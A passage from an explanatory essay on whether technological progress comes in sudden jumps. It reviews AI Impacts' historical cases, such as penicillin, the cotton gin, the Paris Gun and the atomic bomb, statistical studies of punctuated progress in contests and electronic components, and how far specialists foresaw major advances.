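Jumps were also more common in trends that changed shape. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all of them had a jump. The 20 trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to have one. But a big jump can itself make a smooth trend look irregular, so an irregular trend is not necessarily a good warning of a coming jump.

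### Penicillin and the cotton gin

Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin became the preferred treatment for syphilis in the 1940s, and AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* looks for its effect on four measures. Reported American cases fell by about 80 per cent over fifteen years, but the largest yearly change, in 1944, equalled only four years of earlier progress. That comparison is weak because the figures begin in 1941. The sharpest fall in deaths equalled five years of earlier progress and came around 1940, too early for penicillin to have caused it, since even in June 1942 there was only enough American-made penicillin for ten patients.

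Penicillin seems to have raised the cure rate for syphilis mainly because more patients could finish their treatment. The older arsenic and bismuth drugs reportedly cured more than 90 per cent of those who completed treatment, while an early success rate for penicillin was 85 per cent. But the older treatment took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it. If these figures are comparable, the older drugs cured about 23 of every 100 people who started treatment, and penicillin cured about 85.

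Penicillin's effect on the full burden of treatment looks more like a jump. AI Impacts tentatively doubts it was one, because an arsenic drug called Salvarsan had also been a huge improvement in 1910 over mercury, which poisoned many patients and may not have helped. Penicillin did best on this measure, but AI Impacts could not test it properly because there are no good figures for the period.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is even more famous. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* reports that American cotton exports rose from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the turn of the century. Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-Handedly Started the Civil War* notes that Whitney did not invent the gin, since people had used simpler ones for centuries. His version pulled the fibre off with wire teeth instead of squeezing the seeds out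 between rollers.

AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the gin put the amount of cotton ginned per worker per day 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. This estimate is not robust, because most of the data are second- or third-hand claims. It also doesn't account for the damage the gin did to the fibre. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, but some growers were still using foot-powered gins more than sixty years later.

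American cotton production was already rising quickly before Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin in 1793, and AI Impacts found that it continued on a similar path afterwards. This is evidence against the gin having suddenly set off the boom, but the gin may still have been important, because growth might have slowed without it.

A commenter on Sempere's post objects to this approach, arguing that almost any development can look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables, and that it would be better to ask whether its effects were abrupt for the people who had to respond. Sempere answered that his method allows for this. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a discontinuity because it improved so fast, and German submarines became much less effective as a result. Penicillin probably also counts by the commenter's standard, since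 it replaced a year of toxic injections with about a week of treatment.

### The Paris Gun

The Paris Gun was far ahead of its trend and did little for the army that built it. Germany used it in 1918 to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 42 kilometres. Grace gives the previous altitude record as around 1 mile, but this must be a mistake, because a balloon had gone more than four times as high in 1803. AI Impacts' calculation starts from a balloon at 2,700 metres in 1783 and uses a height of about 17 kilometres, reached by another German gun in 1914, as the previous record:

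past rate = (17,000 − 2,700) ÷ 130 ≈ 110 metres a year

size in years = (42,300 − 17,000) ÷ 110 − 4 ≈ 226

AI Impacts gets 227 years from unrounded figures. The gun fired a small shell, wore out its barrels quickly and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no good reason to. If so, the jump reflects a sudden demand for range, with altitude as a side effect, more than a sudden advance in gunnery.

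Some jumps in a feature were more useful. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 nearly doubled the longest span, from 1,850 to about 3,500 feet, and was 132 years ahead of the trend. As of 2016 it carried more motor traffic than any other bridge in the world. Its designer relied on a new theory that a long, heavy deck needs less stiffening because its own weight helps hold it steady. The jump seems to have resulted from both this new idea and the unusual value of the crossing.

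### Effort

Grace suggests that people search harder for small gains on the measures they care about, which could explain why jumps are less common in performance than in features. On a neglected measure, possible gains can accumulate for decades until someone has a reason to use them. The Paris Gun fits this account if Grace is right that it could have been built earlier.

AI Impacts has not tested the idea, which Grace lists as an open question. The table above is not enough to settle it, because features differ from performance measures in other ways. For example, a broader measure usually depends on more parts, so a breakthrough in one part improves the overall measure less, just as free fuel would remove only part of the price of electricity.

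A sudden increase in effort can also cause a jump. The Manhattan Project is the obvious candidate, though its spending probably affected the date of the atomic bomb more than its power. A proper test would compare estimates of spending on improving each measure before its jumps with estimates for similar measures that had none.

### Jumps and changes of rate

Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of the 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Only 20 trends had any jump, so at most six of the other 23 did. The intensity of the brightest artificial light, for example, had been growing by about half a per cent a year until 1943. That year the argon flash, made by sending an explosive's shock wave through argon gas, put it roughly 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. Over the next 65 years, the record grew by an average of 90 per cent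 a year, mostly because of lasers. For printing, the change of rate is clearer than the jump. The time book production took to double fell from 104 years to 43.

Grace concludes that someone who sees a jump should expect a much higher chance of fast progress afterwards, but she counted the changes at a glance and wants the pattern checked. Part of the pattern comes from the method, which measures the first records of a faster trend against the old rate and so will often count them as jumps.

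A jump can also be followed by a long period without further progress, as with the *Great Eastern*. Nothing went higher than the Paris Gun's shells until a German V-2 rocket did in 1942.

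## Long pauses and short bursts in large sets of records

Long pauses like the one after the Paris Gun are common in technology, and so are runs of records set within months of each other. *Punctuated progress* is a pattern of long pauses broken by clusters of new records. The term describes the timing of records, whereas a discontinuity is measured by how far a single record goes beyond the earlier trend. Either can happen without the other. The airspeed record rose in a burst of six small gains in 1952 and 1953, none of them a discontinuity, and the Fairey Delta 2 later produced a discontinuity that did not follow a long pause.

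The idea comes from biology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1972 that species stay much the same for long periods and change in comparatively short ones. In 1990 Anderson and Tushman proposed a similar cycle for technology, based on the history of cement, glass and minicomputers. A breakthrough opens an *era of ferment*, in which rival designs compete. One design eventually becomes the standard, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. Most of the technical progress in these industries came during eras of ferment, and the breakthrough design never became the standard. In *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, Murmann and Frenken (2006) found that later researchers disagreed about what makes a design win, and about whether to look at whole products or their parts.

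In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that progress in 14 technologies looked more like a staircase than the S-curve many managers expected, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that predicts the size of each step and the wait before the next. They tested it on the last five years of data for 25 technologies, including lamps, car batteries and computer displays. Its median error was 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.45 for an exponential curve. A forecast of no change for five years scored 0.24, also better than every smooth curve they tried, so much of the model's advantage came from predicting flat stretches.

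Some of that flatness comes from how progress was measured. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, so laboratory progress did not show up in their data until a company sold something better. They also found little sign that longer pauses led to bigger steps. Typical waits ranged from just over a year for magnetic storage to nearly twenty years for incandescent lamps, and technologies with longer waits tended to have slightly smaller steps. Longer waits were associated with larger steps only after they controlled for other differences, such as the age of the technology and the number of competitors.

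### 6.8 million attempts

A list of records leaves out the attempts that failed to beat them. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers both the records and the failed attempts for more than 6,700 tasks in nine domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| Artificial intelligence benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
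| Biomedical prediction contests | 70 | 15,529 |
| Kaggle data-science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| TopCoder data-science contests | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on very hard problems | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 |

Kaggle accounts for 85 per cent of the attempts, but Yin and Wang also analysed each domain separately and found the same patterns in all nine. For superconductors, they sorted the entries into 33 families by chemical formula and followed the highest critical temperature in each.

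They measured time by counting attempts and counted records without regard to size. The 1987 jump in superconducting temperature therefore counts the same as a gain of a tenth of a kelvin.

### What luck alone would produce

The simplest model of a search is a lottery in which every attempt is an independent draw from the same pool. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one sets a record with probability 1/n. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

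expected records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

A thousand attempts would produce about 7.5 records, and the pauses between them would grow very long. The best of n + w attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is among the first n, and that the next w attempts bring no record, is:

chance of no record in the next w attempts = n ÷ (n + w)

After a thousand attempts, the chance of no new record is one in two over the next thousand attempts and one in eleven over the next ten thousand.

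Yin and Wang's first regularity is that real waits are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very long waits are much more common than they would be if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record. This alone is weak evidence of anything special about innovation, since the lottery has heavy-tailed waits too.

The second regularity is harder to explain by luck. The number of records after n attempts grows faster than ln n, the rate in a lottery, but slower than n, the rate if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record. Yin and Wang's model gives n ÷ ln n, which lies between the two.

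| Attempts (n) | ln n | n ÷ ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 145 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1,086 |

A constant could multiply any of the three curves, so these numbers can't be used to forecast how many records a task will have. The curves differ in how fast they grow. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 raises ln n by a third, n ÷ ln n by a factor of 7.5 and n by a factor of ten. Many other curves also lie between ln n and n, including the square root of n, which is about 32 after a thousand attempts. The data are therefore clearer evidence against both older models than for n ÷ ln n in particular.

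The third regularity, found in all nine domains, is that the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait for the next one usually was. In the lottery, by contrast, the time since the last record does not help predict the time until the next.

This also makes the total number of records hard to predict. If records were independent, the number of records across similar tasks averaging 100 each would have a standard deviation of at most 10. Yin and Wang found that the standard deviation instead grew roughly in proportion to the average, so some tasks had far more records than others in the same domain.

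Differences between tasks could explain part of this regularity. If some contests are harder than others, the waits before and after a typical attempt will both be long in the hard contests and short in the easy ones. The two waits would then be correlated even if earlier records had no effect on later ones.

### Restarts and refinements

Yin and Wang's model produces all three regularities. A solution has very many components, each with a random score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. Some attempts are restarts, which draw a new score for every component. The others are refinements, which take the best solution so far and redraw the score of one component. If the new score is higher, the solution sets a record and the search moves to the next component. If not, the next refinement redraws the same component's score.

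Records come in bursts because each success moves the search to a component that nobody has worked on. That component's score comes from a single draw, so the first new draw beats it half the time. After nine failures on one component, the chance of success on the next try is one in eleven. Several records can therefore follow quickly until the search reaches a component whose score is already high, where it may stall for a long time.

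If the last record came q attempts ago, the model gives approximately:

chance of no record in the next w attempts ≈ n ÷ (n + w) × q ÷ (q + w)

The first fraction covers restarts, and the second covers refinements. Suppose people have attempted a task 1,000 times. The chance that the next 100 attempts bring no record is about 8 per cent if the last record came 10 attempts ago, and about 76 per cent if it came 500 attempts ago.

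Yin and Wang describe the mixture of restarts and refinements as the key driver of punctuated progress, but the proportion of restarts does not appear in the formula. They say the main predictions hold for any share of refinements above zero, even if there are no restarts. In their model, small improvements alone can produce long pauses and sudden bursts, so a cluster of records is not evidence that someone has found a radically new design.

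The pauses also depend on the rule that a search stays with a component until the component improves. Real engineers who get stuck on an engine can work on the wings for a while, which would make the pauses shorter.

The model predicts that records should come faster when people can see the best solution, because they need to see it to refine it. Yin and Wang tested this on the programming contests. The early contests were open throughout, while later ones hid entries for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length. The early and late contests may have differed in other ways, but the pace also picked up within the later contests once entries became visible. That is better evidence, since the record was higher by then and should have been harder to beat.

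In data-science contests with secret entries, the current record holder kept breaking the record at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for everyone else fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. This also fits the model, though record holders may also be more skilled than their rivals.

### From attempts to years

Many attempts can pass between records without many years passing. If laboratories make 100 attempts a year, a wait of 1,000 attempts lasts a decade. At 5,000 attempts a year, the same wait lasts about ten weeks.

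This matters for superconductors because many laboratories began testing copper oxides at once after Bednorz and Müller's discovery. The burst of records in 1987 and 1988 could look much less concentrated if measured in attempts, because each month had so many more of them. A field can also stand still for years because few people are working on it. Yin and Wang's method removes the effect of changes in the amount of work, which helps in studying how a search works but makes their results a poor guide to how sudden progress is in calendar time.

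### Electronic components by year

Distributors of electronic parts list exact specifications for their products, so their catalogues can show progress by year. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) combined about 1.74 million listings from the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. They followed individual *capabilities*, each a single specification of one type of component, such as the clock frequency of memory chips.

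For each year, they found the level that only the top 1 per cent of new products reached. The frontier was the highest such level up to that year. They counted an advance as substantial when the frontier improved by a factor of more than about 1.26 from one year with usable data to the next. An episode was an unbroken run of years with such advances.

In a hand-picked set of 29 capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes (77.8 per cent) lasted a single year. The share stayed between 72 and 83 per cent for thresholds from a factor of about 1.12 to a factor of 2. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first gain supplied an average of 79.3 per cent of the three-year improvement, measured in logarithms. If progress had been perfectly even, the first gain would have supplied a third.

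Few products were near the frontier. In the median capability, 1.46 per cent of listings reached at least three-quarters of the best level so far. The rest of the market could change while the frontier paused. In years when the frontier did not move, the typical number of logic cells in the lower three-quarters of programmable logic chips fell by about a third on average. Manufacturers may have been adding simpler chips for customers who did not need the largest ones.

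### Rare advances and chance

Rare advances would mostly last a single year even if they were scattered at random, so the 77.8 per cent figure is weaker evidence of sudden progress than it sounds. M'Hamdi and Jeong's larger sample of 204 capabilities had 2,449 yearly observations, of which 270, or 11 per cent, were advances. If every year had an independent 11 per cent chance of an advance, 89 per cent of episodes would last one year.

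The same calculation applies to the three-year periods. Each starts with an advance, and the two years after it would usually have none. If all advances were the same size and nothing improved in other years, the first advance would make up, on average, about 89 per cent of the period's total gain.

Both observed figures are lower than this, so progress was no more sudden than it would be if advances were rare and independent. If anything, advances fell in consecutive years somewhat more often than expected by chance, a possible sign of clustering. The comparison is rough, because the 29 capabilities may have had a different rate of advances from the larger sample. Still, it suggests that the figures are high mostly because substantial advances are rare. M'Hamdi and Jeong note that a claim of punctuated equilibrium would need comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

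They did test the timing of advances in the larger sample. The chance of an advance fell as more years passed since the last one, which resembles Yin and Wang's third regularity. Randomly shuffling the advances within each capability's history seldom produced so strong a pattern (p = 0.048), but shuffling them only within eight-year blocks often did (p = 0.716). Slow changes in the rate of progress could therefore explain the pattern, for example if a type of component attracted a lot of investment for a decade and then less. None of their four timing measures clearly differed from chance in the block test, after allowing for the number of tests.

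Yearly data can also make gradual progress look sudden. Twelve small monthly improvements in the same calendar year appear as a single step. Missing years are a bigger problem. A capability that improves by 8 per cent every year never makes a substantial advance in complete data, since 1.08 is well below 1.26. But if two years are missing, three years of growth appear at once, and 1.08 × 1.08 × 1.08 is just enough to pass the threshold. A missing year also splits a long episode into shorter ones, because an episode must consist of consecutive years.

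An improvement of 1.26 times, or a third of a doubling, is also far smaller than most of the historical jumps. If a capability had been doubling every five years, such a step a year after the previous record would equal about 20 months of progress, putting the component only eight months ahead of its trend. For the step to count as a moderate discontinuity of ten years, the capability would have to have been doubling only every 33 years. A large discontinuity would require a doubling time of about 300 years, which is very slow for electronics. Some of the advances were much bigger than the minimum, but M'Hamdi and Jeong did not measure any of them in years of earlier progress.

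### Signs from the surrounding market

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether data on the rest of the market help predict an advance. Their first model used only the frontier's own history, such as its recent progress and the time since its last advance. Their second model also used twenty facts about the surrounding products, including the number of new listings, the gap between the best and typical products, and whether related capabilities had advanced. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained both models on earlier years and compared their predictions.

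The extra information made the forecasts worse. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a year with an advance above a year without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The second model scored 0.042 lower on average and did worse in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident. Of the 40 cases in which it put the chance of an advance between 30 and 40 per cent, only four had one.

Two bad years account for part of the loss. In 2009 there were only four advances to predict, and the second model's score fell to 0.283, far below what guessing would score. Without those two years, the average loss was still 0.024, and a different type of statistical model also did worse with the extra data.

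The twenty added facts gave the model many chances to learn coincidences, especially in the early years, when it had as few as 55 observations to train on. The catalogues also lack prices, sales and the cost of redesigning a product around a new part, which might be better signs of where companies will soon invest. The test is good evidence that these indicators did not help, but better data might help.

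### Additions to the historical cases

Readers suggested many of AI Impacts' trends because they looked abrupt. Yin and Wang instead chose tasks with a clear measure and a full sequence of attempts, which is less biased but favours contests. M'Hamdi and Jeong limited their larger sample to capabilities that had changed by a factor of at least about 1.4, which excluded specifications that hardly changed. Uneven progress was normal in both collections, so an irregular series of records is a poor reason to think something unusual has happened to a technology.

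Long pauses are also weaker evidence of a limit than they may seem. Müller took the lack of a better superconductor after 1973 as a reason to abandon metals, though he also had better reasons for turning to oxides. Suppose physicists had tested materials at a steady pace since 1911 and only luck had decided the results. After 62 years of testing, the chance of going another 13 years without a record, from 1973 to 1986, would have been 62 ÷ 75, or 83 per cent. Real searches set records more often than chance alone would, so the true figure was probably lower, but a pause that long could have happened even if metals were not near their limit.

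Yin and Wang's third regularity gives some support to Grace's suggestion that people should expect faster progress after a jump. A new record was more likely soon after the previous one, at least when they measured time in attempts. But most of their records were probably small, and their analysis doesn't show whether a record equal to a century of progress has the same effect.

Neither study gives a base rate for large jumps, because neither compares the size of each step with the earlier trend. With a date for each of the 38,576 superconductor entries, researchers could calculate how many years of progress at the earlier rate each record represented, both within each chemical family and across all of them. The comparison across families would be essential because, in Yin and Wang's data, a switch from metals to oxides starts a new series instead of adding a step to the old one.

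## Whether the jumps could have been foreseen

For most of the historical jumps, people had other evidence to forecast from besides the past trend. Anyone interested in the Atlantic telegraph, for example, knew of the company's plans two years before the cable worked. An advance can therefore break a trend without surprising specialists, and even one that surprises them can leave everyone plenty of time to respond. In the table, the time from first success to practical use is a rough guide to how much warning people had.

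| Advance | Years ahead of trend | Did specialists expect it? | First success to practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | Its builders did, but disagreed about how well it would work | 8 years, until a lasting cable |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | about 100 to 351 | Yes, several teams were competing to do it | about 20 years, until airliners |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | about 7,000 | Those in the secret projects did, but few had before 1939 | 3 weeks |
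| R-7 missile, 1957 | about 500 | Probably, since American engineers were building a rival | 18 months |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | 140 | Not until a related oxide appeared in 1986 | decades |

The telegraph and the atomic bomb were both thousands of years ahead of their trends. Merchants had eight years between the first transatlantic cable and a lasting one, but the first nuclear test was secret and took place only three weeks before the attack on the people of Hiroshima.

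A smaller jump can be more surprising than a larger one. The first copper oxide superconductor was only 26 years ahead of the trend, but it overturned most physicists' beliefs about which materials were worth testing. YBCO was a larger jump, but by the time it appeared a year later, several laboratories were already looking for something like it.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa, who worked on AI Impacts' collection, describes four of the regularities he noticed in how major technologies arrive.

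The first version of a new technology is usually poor, though the atomic bomb is the clearest exception. The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication, and the earliest equipment for purifying penicillin yielded too little of the drug for the first patient to survive. Korzekwa suggests that people racing to a milestone give up everything that doesn't help them reach it. Theodore Maiman, for example, won the race to build a laser while his competitors worked on more practical designs, which were harder to get right.

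A technology's first version can break a trend even if it works poorly. The 1858 cable was unreliable and soon failed, but it still broke the trend because speed was measured only by how fast a short message crossed the Atlantic.

Progress tends to speed up after a new kind of device appears. The average speed of an Atlantic crossing doubled in roughly 300 years of sail and again in about 50 years of steam, and aircraft doubled it twice in less than 40 years. A new device can be improved in many easy ways, and manufacturers learn from each one they build. Computer hardware is a counterexample, because its exponential improvement stayed remarkably smooth through major changes in its underlying technology.

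Progress often speeds up before a jump, too. Steamships cut the time of an Atlantic crossing to a quarter over about a century, and both the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed the ocean in that period. Korzekwa had difficulty thinking of a clear counterexample, but superconductors provide one, since the first copper oxide superconductor followed 13 years without a new temperature record. The pattern is a weak warning sign because technology was accelerating for much of the period from 1700 to 1950, so almost any advance in those years would have followed unusually fast progress.

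Finally, experts tend to disagree about what will work until something does. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted it was suitable only for surface infections, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection. By contrast, the teams preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919 seem to have had nothing major to disagree about.

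Korzekwa distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from a lack of basic understanding. Researchers disagreed about how stable and soluble penicillin was, but they agreed that the mould produced a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. A commenter pointed out that experts were still arguing about how birds soar when the first aeroplanes flew, and Korzekwa conceded that flight might not fit this distinction.

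Disagreement among experts doesn't help much with forecasting, because they also disagree about ideas that fail. The two patterns about first versions are more useful. Someone who sees a new device that works poorly has a reason to expect a much better one, and perhaps some time to prepare for it.

Korzekwa based all four patterns on impressions from research and did not test them statistically. He estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one is mostly wrong. If the four were independent and equally reliable, each would have about an 84 per cent chance of being broadly right. Most of his examples came from AI Impacts' list of suspected jumps, so the patterns may not apply to technologies that developed more gradually.

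### Why the first atomic bombs worked so well

Korzekwa attributes the exception to the conditions of the Manhattan Project. Its scientists needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and their materials were extremely scarce, so they solved many practical problems before testing any device. He thinks that without these constraints they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon.

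A commenter under his post disagreed, arguing that physics alone explains it. The commenter said that getting enough uranium or plutonium was the hardest part, that a bomb with a critical mass is naturally far stronger than a conventional one, and that designers later had to do a lot of research to make nuclear weapons weak. Korzekwa replied that the useless device would have been too big, not too weak. The simplest plutonium bomb design, for example, would have been too long to fit in an aircraft.

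The commenter answered that the Hiroshima bomb was that kind of crude, heavy prototype, and it still far exceeded every conventional bomb. Korzekwa called this a fair point, but noted that the bomb contained something like a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its builders had a strong reason to get it right the first time. That figure must include most of the cost of the plants. He said that the first useful laser was about as simple as the bomb, and that lasers had at least as great a physical advantage over other lights. But the very first laser was not much use, he said, because its builders could cheaply make another.

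Scarcity helps to explain why the first bomb was light enough to drop from an aircraft, but physics explains most of its lead over TNT. A test device with the energy of the Nagasaki bomb and a weight of 1,000 tons would have been too heavy for any aircraft to carry. It would still have released 20 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, which would have put it more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend.

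Whether the bomb is an exception also depends on what counts as the first version. The Chicago reactor of 1942 was the first device to sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and it initially produced half a watt. If the reactor was the first version, nuclear technology fits Korzekwa's pattern very well.

### Forecasting the missile from rocket records

Grace argues that someone watching rockets catch up with aeroplanes could have predicted the jump in 1957. AI Impacts' altitude records allow a rough check. Ignoring air resistance, the height a rocket reaches grows with the square of its launch speed, so each doubling of height also doubles the squared speed. Rocket heights were doubling about every four years:

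years needed = 4 × log₂(speed needed² ÷ speed now²)

The V-2 that reached an altitude of 174.6 kilometres in 1944 needed a launch speed of about 1.85 kilometres a second. Crossing the narrowest part of the Atlantic requires about 4.6 kilometres a second, which this formula gives for 1955. The R-7's flight of 6,500 kilometres required about 6.4 kilometres a second, which the formula gives for late 1958, but the flight took place in August 1957.

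This is a good forecast, but it benefits from hindsight. The four-year doubling time comes from records up to 1957, so nobody could have used it in 1944. Height records also don't show whether a rocket can carry a heavy warhead. Grace cites no one who published such a forecast at the time. The best evidence in her account that specialists expected long-range missiles is the Atlas, the first American one. It also first launched in 1957, so engineers must have started work on it well before they saw the R-7 fly.

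### Atomic energy before fission

The commenter who disagreed with Korzekwa thought the masses of atoms would have been a better guide to nuclear weapons than the history of explosives. The historical record supports this for the weapons' energy, but not for their date.

Physicists could calculate the energy because a nuclear reaction turns a little mass into energy, according to Einstein's formula E = mc². In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out that four hydrogen atoms, each with a weight of 1.008, could combine into one helium atom with a weight of 4:

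share of mass lost = (4.032 − 4) ÷ 4.032 ≈ 0.8 per cent

That is about 150 million times the energy in the same weight of TNT. Estimates for radioactive elements were also high. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that in 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons estimated the energy in radium at 2.5 million times that of TNT. The most efficient American nuclear weapon, built about forty years later, reached about 5 million times.

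The dates were much harder to foresee. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would inevitably control atomic energy, but that it might happen soon or take a century. Two years later the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the Moon. Niels Bohr, a leading atomic physicist, said in 1936 that practical use of atomic energy seemed more remote as knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced.

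Robert Millikan, the head of the California Institute of Technology, drew the opposite conclusion from the same measurements. He noted that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and that they made up less than 1 per cent of all matter, so he saw no reason to worry. Badash and colleagues point out that he had overlooked the energy from combining light atoms, and that 1 per cent of the Earth's crust is a great deal of material.

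Nobody had a process that could release the energy. In forty years of experiments, physicists had seen atoms emit only small particles, so they did not expect one to split into two large pieces. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested such a split in 1934, but Ord notes that she offered no proof and had little influence.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made the most famous wrong forecast, though how wrong it was depends on the wording. *The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that anyone looking for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge.

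The limited version was correct. The previous year, two of Rutherford's colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts. But at an energy of 1 million electronvolts, only about one proton in 100 million caused a split:

energy returned = 17 million ÷ (100 million × 1 million) ≈ 1 part in 6 million

Better accelerators could hardly have closed such a gap. In January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons might offer another way to get useful energy from atoms, if someone could produce them in quantity using little energy. Fission later made this possible, because each nucleus that splits releases more neutrons.

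Around 1930 Rutherford also privately told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Backreaction relays an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy in public because he feared a new weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's public remarks are poor evidence of what he expected. But many other physicists publicly agreed with him, and they can't all have been hiding what they really expected.

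### Szilard's chain reaction

Szilard read a report of Rutherford's lecture and objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent, according to The New York Review of Books. He soon thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, and in 1934 he applied for a patent, which he later arranged to keep secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes how people have since cited him as someone who predicted nuclear weapons years in advance.

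The patent itself described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, Wellerstein concludes on his blog, Restricted Data. In one of Szilard's schemes, a carbon atom absorbs two neutrons stuck together and releases a single one. A beryllium atom absorbs that neutron and releases another pair. Nobody had observed such pairs, and the chain would not grow because each reaction would start only one more. In another scheme, beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two. That chain could grow, but each reaction would use up energy instead of releasing it.

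Wellerstein thinks physicists in the mid-1930s could reasonably have dismissed Szilard's ideas as too speculative. A commenter on his post defended Szilard, noting that Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that neutrons might form pairs. An early draft of Szilard's patent also named uranium and thorium as possible materials, though he removed that passage and did not expect their atoms to split.

Szilard gave up in December 1938. His last promising element, indium, had failed, and he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month Otto Hahn found that uranium splits. Szilard heard about this in January and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. He had foreseen how a chain reaction might work, but not which element would sustain it or when anyone would find out. His early work mainly helped him to recognise the importance of fission at once.

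### Forecasts after fission

Once physicists knew about fission, the chain reaction was easy to think of. Ord finds that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. In the six years before that, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had done so.

Physicists still disagreed about how likely a chain reaction in uranium was. Szilard recalled that Fermi called it a "remote possibility", meaning about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that people may die. By the end of April 1939, the *New York Times* had discussed the possibility of huge fission explosions, but many physicists thought a bomb was so far off that the next generation would have to build it.

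Estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need varied enormously. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a critical mass of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a layer around it to reflect neutrons. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt that August therefore warned that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to go by ship. In February 1940 Frisch and Peierls lowered the estimate to a pound or two of uranium-235, which was too low. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, though it would have worked with less.

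By 1941 scientists could predict the energy released by an atomic bomb fairly well, but not the bomb's cost. The MAUD Committee expected 10 kilograms of uranium-235 to release as much energy as 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb, which contained more uranium, released about 13,000 tons' worth, reasonably close to the prediction per kilogram. The committee put the operating cost of producing each bomb at $1.4 million, but Ord estimates that the actual cost was about 70 times higher.

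### No theory for the copper oxides

The copper oxides were harder to foresee than the missile or the bomb because no accepted theory suggested that a ceramic containing copper would superconduct at 93 K. Rocket engineers, by contrast, knew what speed they needed, and physicists knew that atoms contained vast amounts of energy.

Many physicists thought BCS theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K, though by 1973 a few had published proposals for much higher temperatures in other materials, such as compressed hydrogen. An open-minded reader in 1985 could therefore have expected the record to rise eventually, but would probably have looked at the wrong materials. Müller found the right class of material by reasoning about strong coupling between electrons and lattice vibrations, even though such vibrations do not seem to explain YBCO's high critical temperature.

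### Choosing a measure after the event

The commenter who disagreed with Korzekwa also objected more generally that, for any invention, someone with enough patience can find a measure and a period over which progress looks smooth. If "continuous" only means that such a measure exists, then every event is continuous, and calling an event continuous explains nothing. Sempere's critic had raised the same objection, giving the example of the coronavirus pandemic, during which the number of cases also rose along a smooth curve.

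The atomic bomb was a huge jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly one in energy per dollar. Someone who wanted a smooth history could report only energy per dollar, and someone who wanted a jump could keep trying measures until one appeared.

The best reply is to choose a measure because people care about it, and to do so before looking at the data. The data can then disprove a claim of smooth progress. For example, if someone in 1850 had picked the time news took to travel from Liverpool to New York, the 1866 cable would have broken the trend even if others later preferred to measure total capacity.

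AI Impacts followed this advice only in part. It excluded measures that hardly anyone cares about, and it counted the bomb as a large jump despite the cost figures. But readers often suggested an event, and the researchers then looked for measures on which it might stand out.

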